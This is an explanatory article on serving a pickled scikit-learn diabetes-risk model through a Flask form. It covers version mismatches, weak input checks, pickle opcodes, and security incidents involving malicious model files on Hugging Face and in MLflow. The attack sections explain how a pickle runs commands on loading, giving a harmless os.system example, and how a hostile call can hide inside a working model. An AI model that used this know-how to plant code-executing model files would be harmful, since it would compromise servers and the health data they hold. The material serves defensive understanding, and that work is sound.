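# Deploying a scikit-learn model behind a web form: pickle files, version mismatches and checks on health data

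## What happens between the web form and the trained model

Deploying a machine-learning model means putting it where other people or programs can send it data and get predictions back. A common way to do this on a small scale uses only free Python software. A developer trains a model with scikit-learn, a library of standard statistical and machine-learning methods, and saves it to a file with pickle, a module that comes with Python. A short web program then loads the file and returns a prediction when someone submits a form. All the code can fit in fifty lines. This setup has two risks. A pickle file from an untrusted source can run an attacker's commands on the server, and the program will return a plausible-looking result for almost any number entered in the form.

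### The path of one prediction

The developer begins by running a training script once, usually on their own computer. The script reads a table of past cases. In a medical example, each row is a person, with a column for each measurement and a last column for the known answer. The script then creates an estimator, scikit-learn's term for an object that learns from data. This learning step is called fitting. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Fitting it means finding one number per measurement column, plus a constant, that together make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The fitted estimator stores these numbers and can apply them to a new row.

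Raw measurements often need preparation before they reach the model. A scaler, for example, learns the mean and spread of each column and expresses every value as its distance from the mean, in units of the spread. New values must be scaled using the same means and spreads, so a scikit-learn pipeline combines the preparation steps and the model in one object, which the developer fits, saves and uses as a whole.

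Python discards everything in memory when the script ends, so the script saves the fitted pipeline to disk as a model file. Pickling turns the Python object into bytes, and unpickling rebuilds the object from them. In a small project, the model file sits in a folder next to the web program. Larger teams tend to use a registry, a server that stores model files with their version numbers and records which version is in use.

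The web program uses a web framework, a library that handles communication with browsers so that the developer writes only the functions that produce answers. Flask and FastAPI are two popular ones for Python. When someone submits the form, the browser sends a request, which is a message containing an address, such as `/risk`, and the typed values, each labelled with its field name. The framework matches the address to a Python function and runs it. That function converts the typed text into numbers, puts them in a row and passes the row to the pipeline. The pipeline returns a probability, which the browser shows as, say, 72%.

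Most such programs load the model file once, at start-up. The University of Münster's *Create an API with Flask* explains that one load is enough because making a prediction reads the model without changing it. Any harmful instructions in the file therefore run before the first visitor types anything.

### The running example: a diabetes-risk form

The 72% figure comes from a logistic regression on a widely used public dataset, the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases' *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*. The dataset covers 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or older, from a population living near Phoenix, Arizona. A woman counts as having diabetes if her blood glucose reached 200 mg/dL two hours after a sugar drink at any survey examination, or if routine medical care found the disease. By this definition, 268 of the women have diabetes and 500 do not. Sigillito's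 *diabetes* (2014), the copy on the data-sharing site OpenML, has more than 131,000 recorded runs on a single prediction task.

The table shows the eight measurements, the coefficients of a plain logistic regression on all 768 rows, and the calculation for the first woman in the file.

| Measurement | Mean in the data | Coefficient | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 3.8 | 0.12318 | 6 | 0.739 |
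| Glucose after two hours (mg/dL) | 120.9 | 0.03516 | 148 | 5.204 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 69.1 | −0.01330 | 72 | −0.957 |
| Triceps skin fold (mm) | 20.5 | 0.00062 | 35 | 0.022 |
| Insulin after two hours (mu U/ml) | 79.8 | −0.00119 | 0 | 0 |
| Body mass index | 32.0 | 0.08970 | 33.6 | 3.014 |
| Pedigree function (diabetes among relatives) | 0.5 | 0.94518 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| Age (years) | 33.2 | 0.01487 | 50 | 0.743 |

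Her zero for insulin stands for a missing measurement. The contributions add up to 9.358. Adding the constant, −8.405, gives a score *z* of 0.953, and the logistic function turns that score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.953)) ≈ 0.72

The model is only modestly accurate even when nothing goes wrong. In *Predicting Type 2 Diabetes Using Logistic Regression and Machine Learning Approaches*, Joshi and Dhakal (2021) classified 77.73% of the women correctly with the same eight inputs and 78.26% with a more elaborate version. Answering "no diabetes" every time would be correct for 65.1%. Their better model missed 109 of the 268 women who had the disease.

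The predicted risk also doesn't apply to everyone who might use the form. *Diabetes incidence and prevalence in Pima Indians* (1978) reported a rate of new cases among the Pima 19 times that of the mostly white population of Rochester, Minnesota. The intercept of a model fitted to Pima women reflects that high background rate, so the model would probably overstate the risk of a woman in Rochester with identical measurements. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* criticizes much of the machine-learning work on Pima data for overlooking this problem. The dataset also provides no evidence about men's risk, because it includes only women.

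### The usual tutorial code

Here is a training script for the example, in the style of the tutorials:

```python
import pickle
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

table = pd.read_csv("diabetes.csv")
answers = table.pop("Outcome")

pipeline = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), LogisticRegression(C=1e6))
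pipeline.fit(table, answers)

with open("diabetes.pkl", "wb") as f:
    pickle.dump(pipeline, f)
```

The large `C` all but switches off a penalty that scikit-learn applies to big coefficients by default. Without the penalty, scaling the columns leaves the predicted probabilities as they were, so the pipeline gives the same 72%. The web program is barely longer:

```python
import pickle
from flask import Flask, render_template, request

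app = Flask(__name__)
with open("diabetes.pkl", "rb") as f:
    pipeline = pickle.load(f)

@app.route("/")
def show_form():
    return render_template("form.html")

@app.route("/risk", methods=["POST"])
def show_risk():
    row = [float(text) for text in request.form.values()]
    probability = pipeline.predict_proba([row])[0, 1]
    return render_template("form.html", risk=f"{probability:.0%}")

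if __name__ == "__main__":
    app.run(debug=True)
```

The `@app.route` lines tie an address to the function below them. `show_form` sends the empty form. `show_risk` does the real work, and `predict_proba` returns the probability of each answer, of which the program keeps the one for diabetes. (Many tutorials call `predict` instead, which returns only 0 or 1.)

The program opens any file with the right name and loads it with `pickle.load(f)`, without checking who made the file or whether anyone has changed it since. This is a security risk because a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out on loading, and an attacker can write some of them. For this reason, scikit-learn's *Model persistence* advises never loading a pickle file from an untrusted source.

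The same line also depends on the server having the same software as the computer that trained the model. scikit-learn does not support loading a model saved with a different version. The model may load anyway, and then give different results or crash the process.

The program next calls `request.form.values()`, which returns the typed values without their field names, in the order they arrived. For an ordinary page, that is the order of the boxes on the screen. If a designer later moves blood pressure above glucose, the woman's blood pressure of 72 goes into the glucose column and her glucose of 148 goes into the blood-pressure column. The program raises no error, and her predicted risk falls from 72% to 6%.

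`float(text)` is the only check on the values. It rejects "abc" but accepts any number, including a negative number of pregnancies. If the woman leaves off the last digit of her glucose reading and types 14, the form shows her a risk of 2%.

Setting `debug=True` in the last line helps during development because it reloads the program after each change, but it also turns on a debugger that can run Python code from the browser and is protected only by a PIN.

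Nobody has a census of small prediction services, but examples of these practices are easy to find and very similar. Tooba Jamal's diabetes tutorial for freeCodeCamp has the same `pickle.load`, the same `request.form.values()` and the same `debug=True`, and trains on a table stripped of its column names. Educative's *How to deploy machine learning model with Flask* puts column names back, but by position, so a misplaced value gets the wrong label. Giri's *End to End Diabetes Prediction Application Using Machine Learning*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, reads each field by name, which fixes the ordering problem, but it sets no limits on the values and allows any scikit-learn version from 0.18 upwards. GeeksforGeeks' *Diabetes Prediction Machine Learning Project Using Python Streamlit* uses a ready-made model file, with no training script to show where it came from.

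Newer tutorials built on FastAPI are somewhat better, because the developer declares a type for every field and the framework rejects requests that don't match. But type checks are weak, because they accept numbers on the wrong scale. Machine Learning Mastery's *Step-by-Step Guide to Deploying Machine Learning Models with FastAPI and Docker* uses a different diabetes dataset, with columns already rescaled, and its sample request gives a patient's age as 0.05. A person would type 50, which would also pass the type check. The guide fixes the server's scikit-learn at version 1.6.1, but following its instructions on the training computer installs whatever version is newest at the time.

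Tutorialspoint's *Machine Learning* is an exception in two ways. Its form has a minimum and maximum for each field (although the minimum for glucose is zero), and its service trains a model on made-up sample data instead of loading one from a file.

The pattern is also used outside exercises. In *Deploy a machine learning model using Flask*, the developer fldiaz describes building a form on a pickled model for a client who needed to forecast book sales.

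Two studies measured how many repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contain pickle files. *PickleBall* (2025) found them in about 44.9% of repositories. *DITTO* (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New projects may well be moving away from pickle, but the samples differ too much to measure the change. Hugging Face also hosts mainly neural networks, so neither figure is strong evidence of how often scikit-learn models behind web forms use pickle.

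### A hostile file and a bad form entry

These weak points could harm different people in different ways. To attack through the model file, someone needs control over its contents. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), an attacker who controls a pickle's opcodes (its individual instructions) can run code of their choice while Python loads the file. The attacker might publish an attractive ready-made model, or overwrite the file in a shared folder or registry. The operator is the direct victim, since the code runs with all the permissions of the web service. Visitors can also be harmed if the server keeps what they typed.

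The browser sends a form entry as text, `float` turns it into a number or raises an error, and the pipeline does arithmetic with the result. None of these steps unpickles anything, so typing into an ordinary form cannot trigger a malicious pickle. A hostile visitor can still send nonsense or cause errors, which is one more reason to switch the debugger off.

The more likely harm comes from an honest mistake, and it affects the person reading the result. A woman whose measurements should give a 72% probability of diabetes might see 2% and skip a blood test, while another might get a false alarm. Blunt wording makes this worse. The result page in Giri's project displays a statement that the visitor has diabetes or that she doesn't, with no probability.

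Limits on the glucose field can catch typing errors, which lead to a wrong risk estimate even when the model file is genuine, but they will not stop a malicious model file.

The two threats combine only where a service unpickles data that its users supply. A page might let visitors upload their own model file, or the program might keep a pickled object in a cookie, which the browser stores and sends back with each request. The visitor then controls the bytes, so an attacker needs no access to the operator's files. To check for this problem, a developer can search the service's code for every call that unpickles, such as `pickle.load`, `pickle.loads` and `joblib.load` (joblib is a pickle-based alternative popular for scikit-learn models), and determine who can write the bytes each call reads.

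## Saving the fitted model: what a pickle file contains

The training script saves the fitted pipeline with `pickle.dump(pipeline, f)`. The file holds the numbers that the pipeline learned and the names of the classes and functions needed to rebuild it, but not their code. Python looks for that code on the server when it loads the file, so the server needs scikit-learn, NumPy (the array library that scikit-learn builds on) and any of the developer's own code that the pipeline uses.

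### From a pipeline to bytes

A Python class contains code, and each object made from the class has its own attributes, which are named values. The diabetes pipeline is an object of the class `Pipeline`. Its attribute `steps` is a list that contains the scaler and the logistic regression, each with its own attributes. `pickle.dump` writes the name of the pipeline's class and then its attributes, and does the same for any objects it finds among them. Pickle has built-in encodings for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries.

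The scaler stores a mean, a variance and a standard deviation for each of the eight columns, and the logistic regression stores eight coefficients and a constant. These learned values total 33 numbers, or 264 bytes. The file also contains settings such as `C=1e6`, but not the 768 rows of training data, because neither step keeps them. Some estimators do keep their training data. A k-nearest-neighbours model needs it to find the most similar past cases, so anyone who obtains its pickle file also obtains the health records.

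Loading reverses the process. For the scaler, it amounts to two lines:

```python
scaler = StandardScaler.__new__(StandardScaler)  # a blank object
scaler.__dict__.update(saved_attributes)         # put the values back
```

Creating an object normally calls its class's `__init__` method, which stores the settings. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that unpickling usually skips `__init__` and restores the saved attributes directly. The scaler therefore comes back already fitted, but any checks in `__init__` don't run. If a newer release of the class sets a new attribute in `__init__`, an object saved under an older release will lack that attribute when it is loaded.

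Copying attributes doesn't work for every object. The same documentation describes a class that keeps a text file open and reads it line by line. Pickle cannot save an open file, so the class has a `__getstate__` method that leaves the file out and a `__setstate__` method that reopens it on loading and skips to the line where reading had stopped.

A class can also take over the whole rebuilding step by defining a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a callable (such as a function or a class) and the arguments to call it with. `pickle.dump` writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file. On loading, Python makes the call and uses the result as the rebuilt object. *PickleBall* gives the example of a library whose `Tensor` class (a tensor is an array of numbers) returns a function for reading model weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read. NumPy arrays use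 the same mechanism. An ordinary, harmless model file therefore contains function calls, and an attacker only has to substitute a different function.

### Reading the opcodes

A pickle file is a program for a simple interpreter, often called the pickle machine. Comments in Python's source code, copied on remotebranch.eu, describe how it works. The machine runs each instruction, or opcode, once and in order, with no loops or conditions. It has a stack, where opcodes add and remove objects at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects to be reused. When the machine reaches the opcode `STOP`, it returns the object on top of the stack.

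Python's `pickletools` module lists a pickle file's opcodes without executing them. In Real Python's example output for the pair `(1, 2)`, two `BININT1` opcodes push the numbers onto the stack, `TUPLE2` replaces them with a pair, `MEMOIZE` stores the pair in the memo, and `STOP` ends the program. To inspect the diabetes model, the developer types `python -m pickletools -a diabetes.pkl`. The `-a` option adds a short description to each line, according to Python's *pickletools* documentation. A similar command, `python -m pickle diabetes.pkl`, loads the file to display it, which runs any code the file contains.

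The listing below is for a `StandardScaler` fitted only to the glucose column. It is reconstructed from the rules of the pickle format, not copied from real output, and it leaves out byte positions, memo entries and most attributes.

```text
PROTO             5                              protocol version
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'sklearn.preprocessing._data'  push the module's name
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'StandardScaler'               push the class's name
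STACK_GLOBAL                                     import the class
EMPTY_TUPLE                                      push "no arguments"
NEWOBJ                                           make a blank scaler
EMPTY_DICT                                       push an empty dictionary
MARK                                             attributes start here
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'with_mean'                    a setting ...
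NEWTRUE                                          ... and its value
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'mean_'                        a learned attribute
SHORT_BINUNICODE  'numpy._core.numeric'          push a module's name
SHORT_BINUNICODE  '_frombuffer'                  push a function's name
STACK_GLOBAL                                     import the function
MARK                                             arguments start here
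BYTEARRAY8        b'\x00\x00\x00\x00@9^@'        the mean, in eight bytes
...                                              number type, array shape
TUPLE                                            bundle the arguments
REDUCE                                           call the function
...                                              more learned attributes
SHORT_BINUNICODE  '_sklearn_version'
SHORT_BINUNICODE  '1.8.0'
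SETITEMS                                         fill the dictionary
BUILD                                            set the attributes
STOP                                             return the scaler
```

The eight bytes after `BYTEARRAY8` encode 120.89453125, the mean glucose reading, which is rounded to 120.9 in the earlier table. The code that subtracts this mean from a new reading is in scikit-learn rather than the file, which has only the two pieces of text Python uses to find that code.

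Four opcodes matter most for the rest of the process. `STACK_GLOBAL` takes a module name and the name of a class or function off the stack, imports the module and pushes that class or function. (Older pickles use `GLOBAL`, which is followed directly by both names.) `NEWOBJ` makes a blank object from a class. `REDUCE` takes a callable and its arguments off the stack, calls it with them and pushes the result; here it turns the raw bytes into a NumPy array. `BUILD` sets an object's attributes, or passes them to the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one. Most of the other opcodes do what *DITTO* calls "routine object reconstruction", such as pushing a number or filling a list.

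The memo prevents duplicates. One test case in the pickletools source is a list that contains the same object twice. Its pickle has instructions for building the object once, then a single opcode that fetches it from the memo for the second position. After loading, both positions hold the same object, so a change to it shows up in both.

### Protocol versions and what Python guarantees

The pickle format has successive versions, called protocols. A higher protocol can store some objects more compactly, but reading it requires a newer version of Python.

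| Protocol | Available since | Default in | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original format | | Mostly readable as text |
| 1 | Early versions of Python | | Binary, more compact |
| 2 | Python 2.3 | | Smaller records for objects of most classes |
| 3 | Python 3.0 | 3.0 to 3.7 | Support for raw bytes; Python 2 cannot read it |
| 4 | Python 3.4 | 3.8 to 3.13 | Very large objects, more kinds of object |
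| 5 | Python 3.8 | 3.14 onwards | Faster handling of large blocks of data |

The training script doesn't specify a protocol, so it writes protocol 4 under Python 3.13 and protocol 5 under Python 3.14. The server needs no matching setting, because Python detects the protocol from the file, but its Python version must support that protocol. Python 3.7 cannot read protocol 5, so a developer whose server runs it would have to save the model with `protocol=4`. For models with large arrays, the scikit-learn documentation recommends setting `protocol=5` explicitly, since it saves memory and time.

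Python's developers promise that newer versions will still read older pickles. They keep this promise by adding new opcodes without ever changing the meaning of existing ones, so a file from 2010 is still a valid program for today's pickle machine.

The promise covers only the format. `STACK_GLOBAL` will always mean "import this name", but nobody guarantees that the name will still exist. The scaler's listing, for example, records its class under `sklearn.preprocessing._data`, although users import it from `sklearn.preprocessing`. By Python convention, the underscore marks a private module, which the library's developers may rename or move without notice. In one GitHub bug report, a saved random forest failed to load because the installed scikit-learn had no module called `sklearn.ensemble._forest`. The maintainer who replied suspected that the user had saved the model under version 0.22.1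 and was loading it under 0.21.3.

### Choosing between pickle, joblib and cloudpickle

Joblib and a third library, cloudpickle, share pickle's security risk because both build on its format. The differences between the three are practical.

| | pickle | joblib | cloudpickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large arrays | Efficient with protocol 5 | Efficient | Similar to pickle |
| Memory mapping | No | Yes, for uncompressed files | No |
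| Compression | As a separate step | Built in | As a separate step |
| Function defined in a notebook | Saves its name | Saves its name | Saves its code |
| Loading under another Python version | Format supported | Not fully supported | Not supported |

Joblib's main advantage is for large models on busy servers. A web server such as gunicorn usually runs several copies of the program, called workers, to answer several visitors at once. If each worker loads the model separately, each holds its own copy in memory. With memory mapping, the operating system keeps one copy of the file's array data in memory for all the workers to share. joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading* presents this as the standard use case. Four workers serving a model with 2 GB of coefficients would need about 8 GB with separate copies and about 2 GB with a shared one. The developer turns on memory mapping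 by loading the model with `mmap_mode="r"`, though it makes no difference for a model with 33 learned numbers.

Joblib can also compress the file, either through the `compress` option or automatically when the file name ends in an extension such as `.gz`. But compressed files can't be memory-mapped. According to joblib's reference page, compression can also slow loading significantly and uses extra memory during both saving and loading. It makes sense for a model that must be sent over a slow connection, but much less sense for one stored on the server's own disk.

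Some advice about joblib is out of date. The same reference page still says that an uncompressed save puts each array in a separate file, which would mean copying several files to the server. But Varoquaux, who started joblib, announced in a post about version 0.10 that all arrays now go into one file. Joblib's speed advantage has also shrunk, because protocol 5 lets plain pickle store large arrays efficiently. For the diabetes form, plain pickle does everything that joblib would.

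### A function that the server cannot find

Cloudpickle is for a different problem, which often appears the first time a developer adds a preparation step of their own. In the diabetes data, zeros stand for missing measurements not only in the insulin column but also in glucose, blood pressure, skin fold and body mass index. Suppose the developer writes a function in a notebook (an interactive document for running Python) to mark these zeros as missing. `FunctionTransformer`, a scikit-learn class that turns an ordinary function into a pipeline step, puts it into the pipeline, and `SimpleImputer` then fills the gaps with the column's median:

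```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.impute import SimpleImputer
from sklearn.preprocessing import FunctionTransformer

def zeros_to_missing(rows):
    rows = np.array(rows, dtype=float)
    measured = rows[:, 1:6]        # glucose to body mass index
    measured[measured == 0] = np.nan
    return rows

pipeline = make_pipeline(
    FunctionTransformer(zeros_to_missing),
    SimpleImputer(strategy="median"),
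    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(C=1e6),
)
```

Fitting the model, saving it and loading it again in the same notebook all work. Loading it there is a misleading test, because on the server `pickle.load` raises an `AttributeError` and the web program doesn't start.

The cause is the name that pickle recorded. Python calls whichever program it is currently running `__main__`, and it treats code typed into a notebook as part of `__main__` too. The file therefore contains an instruction to import `zeros_to_missing` from `__main__`. In the notebook, that leads to the right function. On the server, `__main__` is the web program, which has no function of that name. (If it happened to have a different function with the same name, Python would use that one without any warning.)

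Pasting the function into the web program, `app.py`, often fixes the error during development, but not under gunicorn, a production server. When the developer types `python app.py`, `app.py` is `__main__`, and Python finds the function. Under gunicorn, `__main__` is gunicorn's own start-up program and `app.py` is an imported module called `app`, so the error returns.

The lasting fix is to move the function into a module that both computers can import, preferably as a small installable package. The developer puts it in a file such as `diabetes_prep.py`, adds a short configuration file with a name and version number, and installs the package on both machines with `pip install`. The training script then imports the function with `from diabetes_prep import zeros_to_missing`. The developer has to run the script again, because the old model file still records the function's module as `__main__`.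 The new file records it as `diabetes_prep`, which refers to the same module on both machines. A class defined in a notebook causes the same error and has the same fix.

Python's developers kept the code outside the file on purpose, so that when someone fixes a bug in a function or class, objects saved earlier will use the corrected version. For a fitted model, this is also a risk. If the developer later changes `zeros_to_missing` to treat zero pregnancies as missing too, the old model's predictions for women who have never been pregnant will change, even though the model file is the same. The package's version number therefore belongs with the model, as does scikit-learn's.

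Cloudpickle removes the need for the package by saving the function's code in the file. The developer replaces `pickle.dump` with `cloudpickle.dump`, and the server can still use `pickle.load` if cloudpickle is installed there. Cloudpickle also saves values the function depends on. In the example on the project's page in the Python package index (PyPI, *cloudpickle*), a function that adds a constant of 42 to its input still turns 43 into 85 after loading.

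The process that loads a cloudpickle file must run exactly the same version of Python as the process that saved it, and the project strongly discourages long-term storage. According to a comment in a copy of the source code kept by Apache, cloudpickle is meant for sending work between programs running at the same time, so it favours speed over compatibility. A model file behind a web form may stay in use for years, and a routine Python upgrade on the server could make it unreadable.

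Cloudpickle saves code only for functions defined in the notebook or script itself. If `zeros_to_missing` is in a separate file on the developer's laptop, cloudpickle records just its name, as pickle would, and the server fails in the same way. The developer can override this with `register_pickle_by_value`, which the project still labels experimental. scikit-learn's documentation says cloudpickle "might be a last resort" for pipelines with custom parts. It is reasonable for a week-long demonstration on an identical Python installation, but for anything longer, putting the function in a package is worth the extra half hour.

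A function written in Python's one-line `lambda` form fails earlier, during saving, because pickle can't save it. The developer sees the error, but opening `diabetes.pkl` for writing has already emptied the existing file, and pickle may have written part of the new one before stopping. If the web program reads from the same folder, it has lost its working model. Saving under a temporary name and renaming the file after `pickle.dump` finishes prevents this.

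## How loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code

An attacker can use the opcodes that rebuild a scaler's arrays to run operating-system commands instead.

### A harmless example, opcode by opcode

Python's documentation demonstrates the problem with a pickle that prints two words:

```python
pickle.loads(b"cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.")
```

`pickle.loads` works like `pickle.load` but takes the bytes instead of a file. Each `\n` is a line break. The 35 bytes use protocol 0 and contain six opcodes.

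| Bytes | Opcode | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cos\nsystem\n` | `GLOBAL` | Imports the module `os` and pushes its function `system` | function |
| `(` | `MARK` | Pushes a marker to show where the arguments start | function, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'\n` | `STRING` | Pushes the text | function, marker, text |
| `t` | `TUPLE` | Bundles everything above the marker | function, bundle |
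| `R` | `REDUCE` | Calls the function with the bundle as its arguments and pushes the result | 0 |
| `.` | `STOP` | Returns the top object | empty |

Python's standard `os` module contains functions for working with the operating system. One of them, `system`, runs a piece of text as a command, as if someone had typed it into a terminal. The command here is `echo`, which prints the words that follow it, so "hello world" appears on the screen at the `REDUCE` step. `os.system` then returns 0 to signal success. That 0 goes onto the stack, and `pickle.loads` returns it as the loaded object.

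Every opcode in this example works normally, just as in the scaler's file. By default, Python imports any function named in the file and has no list of functions suitable for rebuilding objects.

`os.system`, unlike `zeros_to_missing`, comes with every Python installation, so a malicious file can work on a server the attacker knows almost nothing about.

### Why checking the loaded object is too late

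A cautious developer might check that the file really contained a pipeline:

```python
with open("diabetes.pkl", "rb") as f:
    pipeline = pickle.load(f)            # a hostile call runs here
if not isinstance(pipeline, Pipeline):   # too late to prevent it
    raise TypeError("diabetes.pkl does not hold a pipeline")
```

If `diabetes.pkl` held the "hello world" pickle, the check would correctly reject the 0, but the command would already have run. Catching errors during loading doesn't help either. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, made a pickle that creates a small text file on disk, then damaged a copy of the pickle just before its end. Loading the damaged copy stopped with an error but still created the text file, because Python doesn't check that the whole pickle is valid before running the first opcode.

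A more careful attacker can avoid causing any failure by placing the hostile call among the instructions for a genuine model, which then loads with all its coefficients intact. Researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that secures AI systems, demonstrated this with scikit-learn in the *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024). They trained an ordinary regression model and saved it with a hostile object inside. Anyone who loaded the file would run the hostile code and still receive a fitted model.

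In the diabetes service, the 50-year-old woman from the running example would still see a risk of 72%. The model's accuracy on test data would not change, and no error would appear in the log. Testing the predictions therefore can't reveal this kind of attack.

The attacker's code runs with the web service's permissions, so it may be able to read the database password and the health values that visitors have submitted. It runs every time the model is loaded. If four gunicorn workers each load the model, the code runs four times, and it runs again in each worker after every restart. If an operator deletes a program that the code installed but leaves the model file in place, the next restart will reinstall it.

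Someone who can edit the model file can also do harm without running any code. Lowering the model's constant by 3 would cut the woman's displayed risk from 72% to 11%. Switching to a file format that cannot run code would not prevent this, so the operator still has to control who can change the file.

### How a hostile file reaches a small web service

The access an attacker needs ranges from an ordinary web browser to control of the developer's computer.

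| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a public hub | An account on the hub, and a developer who chooses the model | The developer's computer, then the server if the file goes there |
| An upload form for models | The web page, plus an account if the form requires one | The server, as soon as it loads the upload |
| A storage bucket or registry | Permission to write there, perhaps from a leaked password | Every machine that loads the model from there |
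| The training machine | Control of the computer, or of a package installed on it | That computer, and every server that loads its models |
| A pickled cookie | A browser | The server, when it reads the cookie |
| A pickled cache entry | Permission to write to the cache | Every program that reads the entry |

An upload form is an attacker's easiest way in, because the service is designed to load strangers' files. A teaching site that lets students upload models and compares their accuracy is at risk even if every student is honest, because anyone who obtains a student's password can upload a file too.

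Flask's built-in session cookies don't have this weakness, because Flask stores them as signed JSON, a text format for plain data. According to the Python documentation, reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run code. The danger arises when a developer pickles something more complicated, such as a half-finished questionnaire, into their own cookie. The documentation suggests using Python's `hmac` module to sign data that needs protection from tampering. The server computes the signature with a secret key, and the signature won't match if someone changes the data without knowing that key.

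A cache stores recent results so that a program doesn't have to repeat slow work. Outsiders normally can't write to it, but several programs may share one. An attacker who breaks into the least protected program can put a malicious pickle in the cache for the others to load.

Signatures offer little protection if the attacker controls the training machine. The developer's own script would sign the malicious file with the real key, and the server would accept it. The attacker may not need to break into the machine directly, because a malicious Python package can alter the model just before the script saves it.

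Pickle adds the most risk where more people can change the models than can change the code. An attacker who can already overwrite `app.py` doesn't need a malicious pickle. But a hospital team might review every code change and still let ten analysts and an automatic retraining job write to the bucket that holds the models. If the server unpickles those models, all ten analysts can run code on it, and so can anyone who steals one of their passwords.

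Using pickle adds little risk to the diabetes form if the developer trains the model and keeps it next to `app.py`, with the same permissions on both files. Downloading a ready-made `diabetes.pkl` from a stranger's project is much riskier.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Loading either model ran the code, which opened a connection to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's machine. Both models were in the format of PyTorch, a neural network library whose model files usually contain pickles. The malicious code came at the start of the file and the rest was broken, so the victim would have seen an error only after the code had run.

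Hugging Face's upload scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs notified the site on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed the models in less than 24 hours and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs identified no victims. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes ReversingLabs' view that the models looked more like a test of a new technique than an active attack.

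Another security company, Rapid7, found files with a clearer criminal purpose. Its report *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files that a suspicious Hugging Face account had uploaded. When loaded, they ran commands that downloaded and started a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. That program was built with VShell, a tool originally meant for authorised security tests. Rapid7 says suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have used VShell in other attacks, but does not attribute these files to anyone.

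Two of the files Rapid7 examined were only 495 bytes long, less than twice the size of the diabetes pipeline's learned numbers, so they could not have held a useful neural network. Anyone who loaded one would soon have noticed it contained no working model. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the account's files when Rapid7 examined them. The attackers in both cases were less careful than HiddenLayer's researchers, whose malicious file returned a real model.

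These reports prove that people have put working malicious pickles on a major public hub. They are much weaker evidence of how common such files are, since a well-hidden one is less likely to be reported. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. All the files were for PyTorch, but the same opcodes would run in a scikit-learn file.

ReversingLabs argues that the usual advice to load pickles only from trusted sources conflicts with the purpose of an open hub, where people go to use strangers' work. The advice is easier to follow for a small scikit-learn model than for a large neural network, because a developer can retrain the diabetes model from the public table in seconds.

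### Flaws in MLflow and attacks on its servers

Organisations with several models often keep them in MLflow, a free platform that records training runs and includes a model registry. SecurityWeek reports that MLflow is downloaded more than 60 million times a month. This figure is a poor guide to the number of public servers, because automated systems can install the same package many times a day.

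On 4 June 2024 HiddenLayer disclosed a set of flaws in MLflow. Nine of them involve unpickling and are listed as CVE-2024-37052 to CVE-2024-37060 in an international catalogue of publicly known security flaws. Eight of the nine cover seven kinds of saved model, including scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow models, and the ninth concerns a file used by MLflow's project templates.

An attacker trains a scikit-learn model, hides a malicious object in it and uploads it to the MLflow registry under an ordinary name. When a colleague or a web service later requests version 1 of that model, MLflow fetches the file and loads it with pickle or cloudpickle, depending on which the attacker chose. Either library runs the malicious code on the machine that requested the model.

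According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2024-37052* (2024), the flaw affects every MLflow version from 1.1.0 onwards. Its severity score of 8.8 out of 10 assumes that the attacker needs no account but a user must take some action, such as loading the model. When the record appeared, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted no known attacks that used the flaw.

HiddenLayer first wrote to MLflow's developers on 20 December 2023. They acknowledged the report on 27 February, after four reminders, and HiddenLayer published its findings more than three months later, when there was still no fix. Snyk, a company that tracks vulnerabilities in software packages, still lists no fixed version for the flaw in how MLflow loads models from pmdarima, a forecasting library.

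MLflow's developers have since given users ways to avoid pickle. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* describes an option to save scikit-learn models with skops, a library that does not rely on pickle. Version 3.18.0 also lets operators set `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION` to `false`, which makes MLflow reject pickled models and models that come with their own Python files, since those files can run code without a pickle. The default is still `true` to keep existing projects working, so an operator who upgrades MLflow and changes nothing else can still load a malicious pickle.

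The setting has almost no effect on the cloud services of Databricks, the company that created MLflow. Pickled models always load there, on the grounds that Databricks protects its model store from unauthorised changes. That is a reasonable defence against tampering with stored files, but it doesn't stop an authorised user from uploading a malicious model.

An attacker can also tamper with the copies that a server downloads from a protected store. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) describes how MLflow versions before 3.11.0 created some temporary folders that any user of the same machine could write to. Other folders, meant for downloaded models, were open to every member of the user's group. Someone with an ordinary account could change a pickled model after it was downloaded but before it was loaded, and so run code with the permissions of the person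 or service that loaded it. The risk was greatest where several machines shared a network folder, as on Databricks. An earlier fix for the same kind of problem had been incomplete.

The attacks on MLflow servers in August 2026 used a different type of flaw. MLflow can send a message to another program when something happens to a model, and it has a function for testing the receiving address. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026), anyone could use that function without logging in. MLflow checked the address, but an attacker could still redirect the request to a private address inside the organisation's network and read the reply. Some private addresses belong to cloud services that give passwords and access keys to programs on the same machine.

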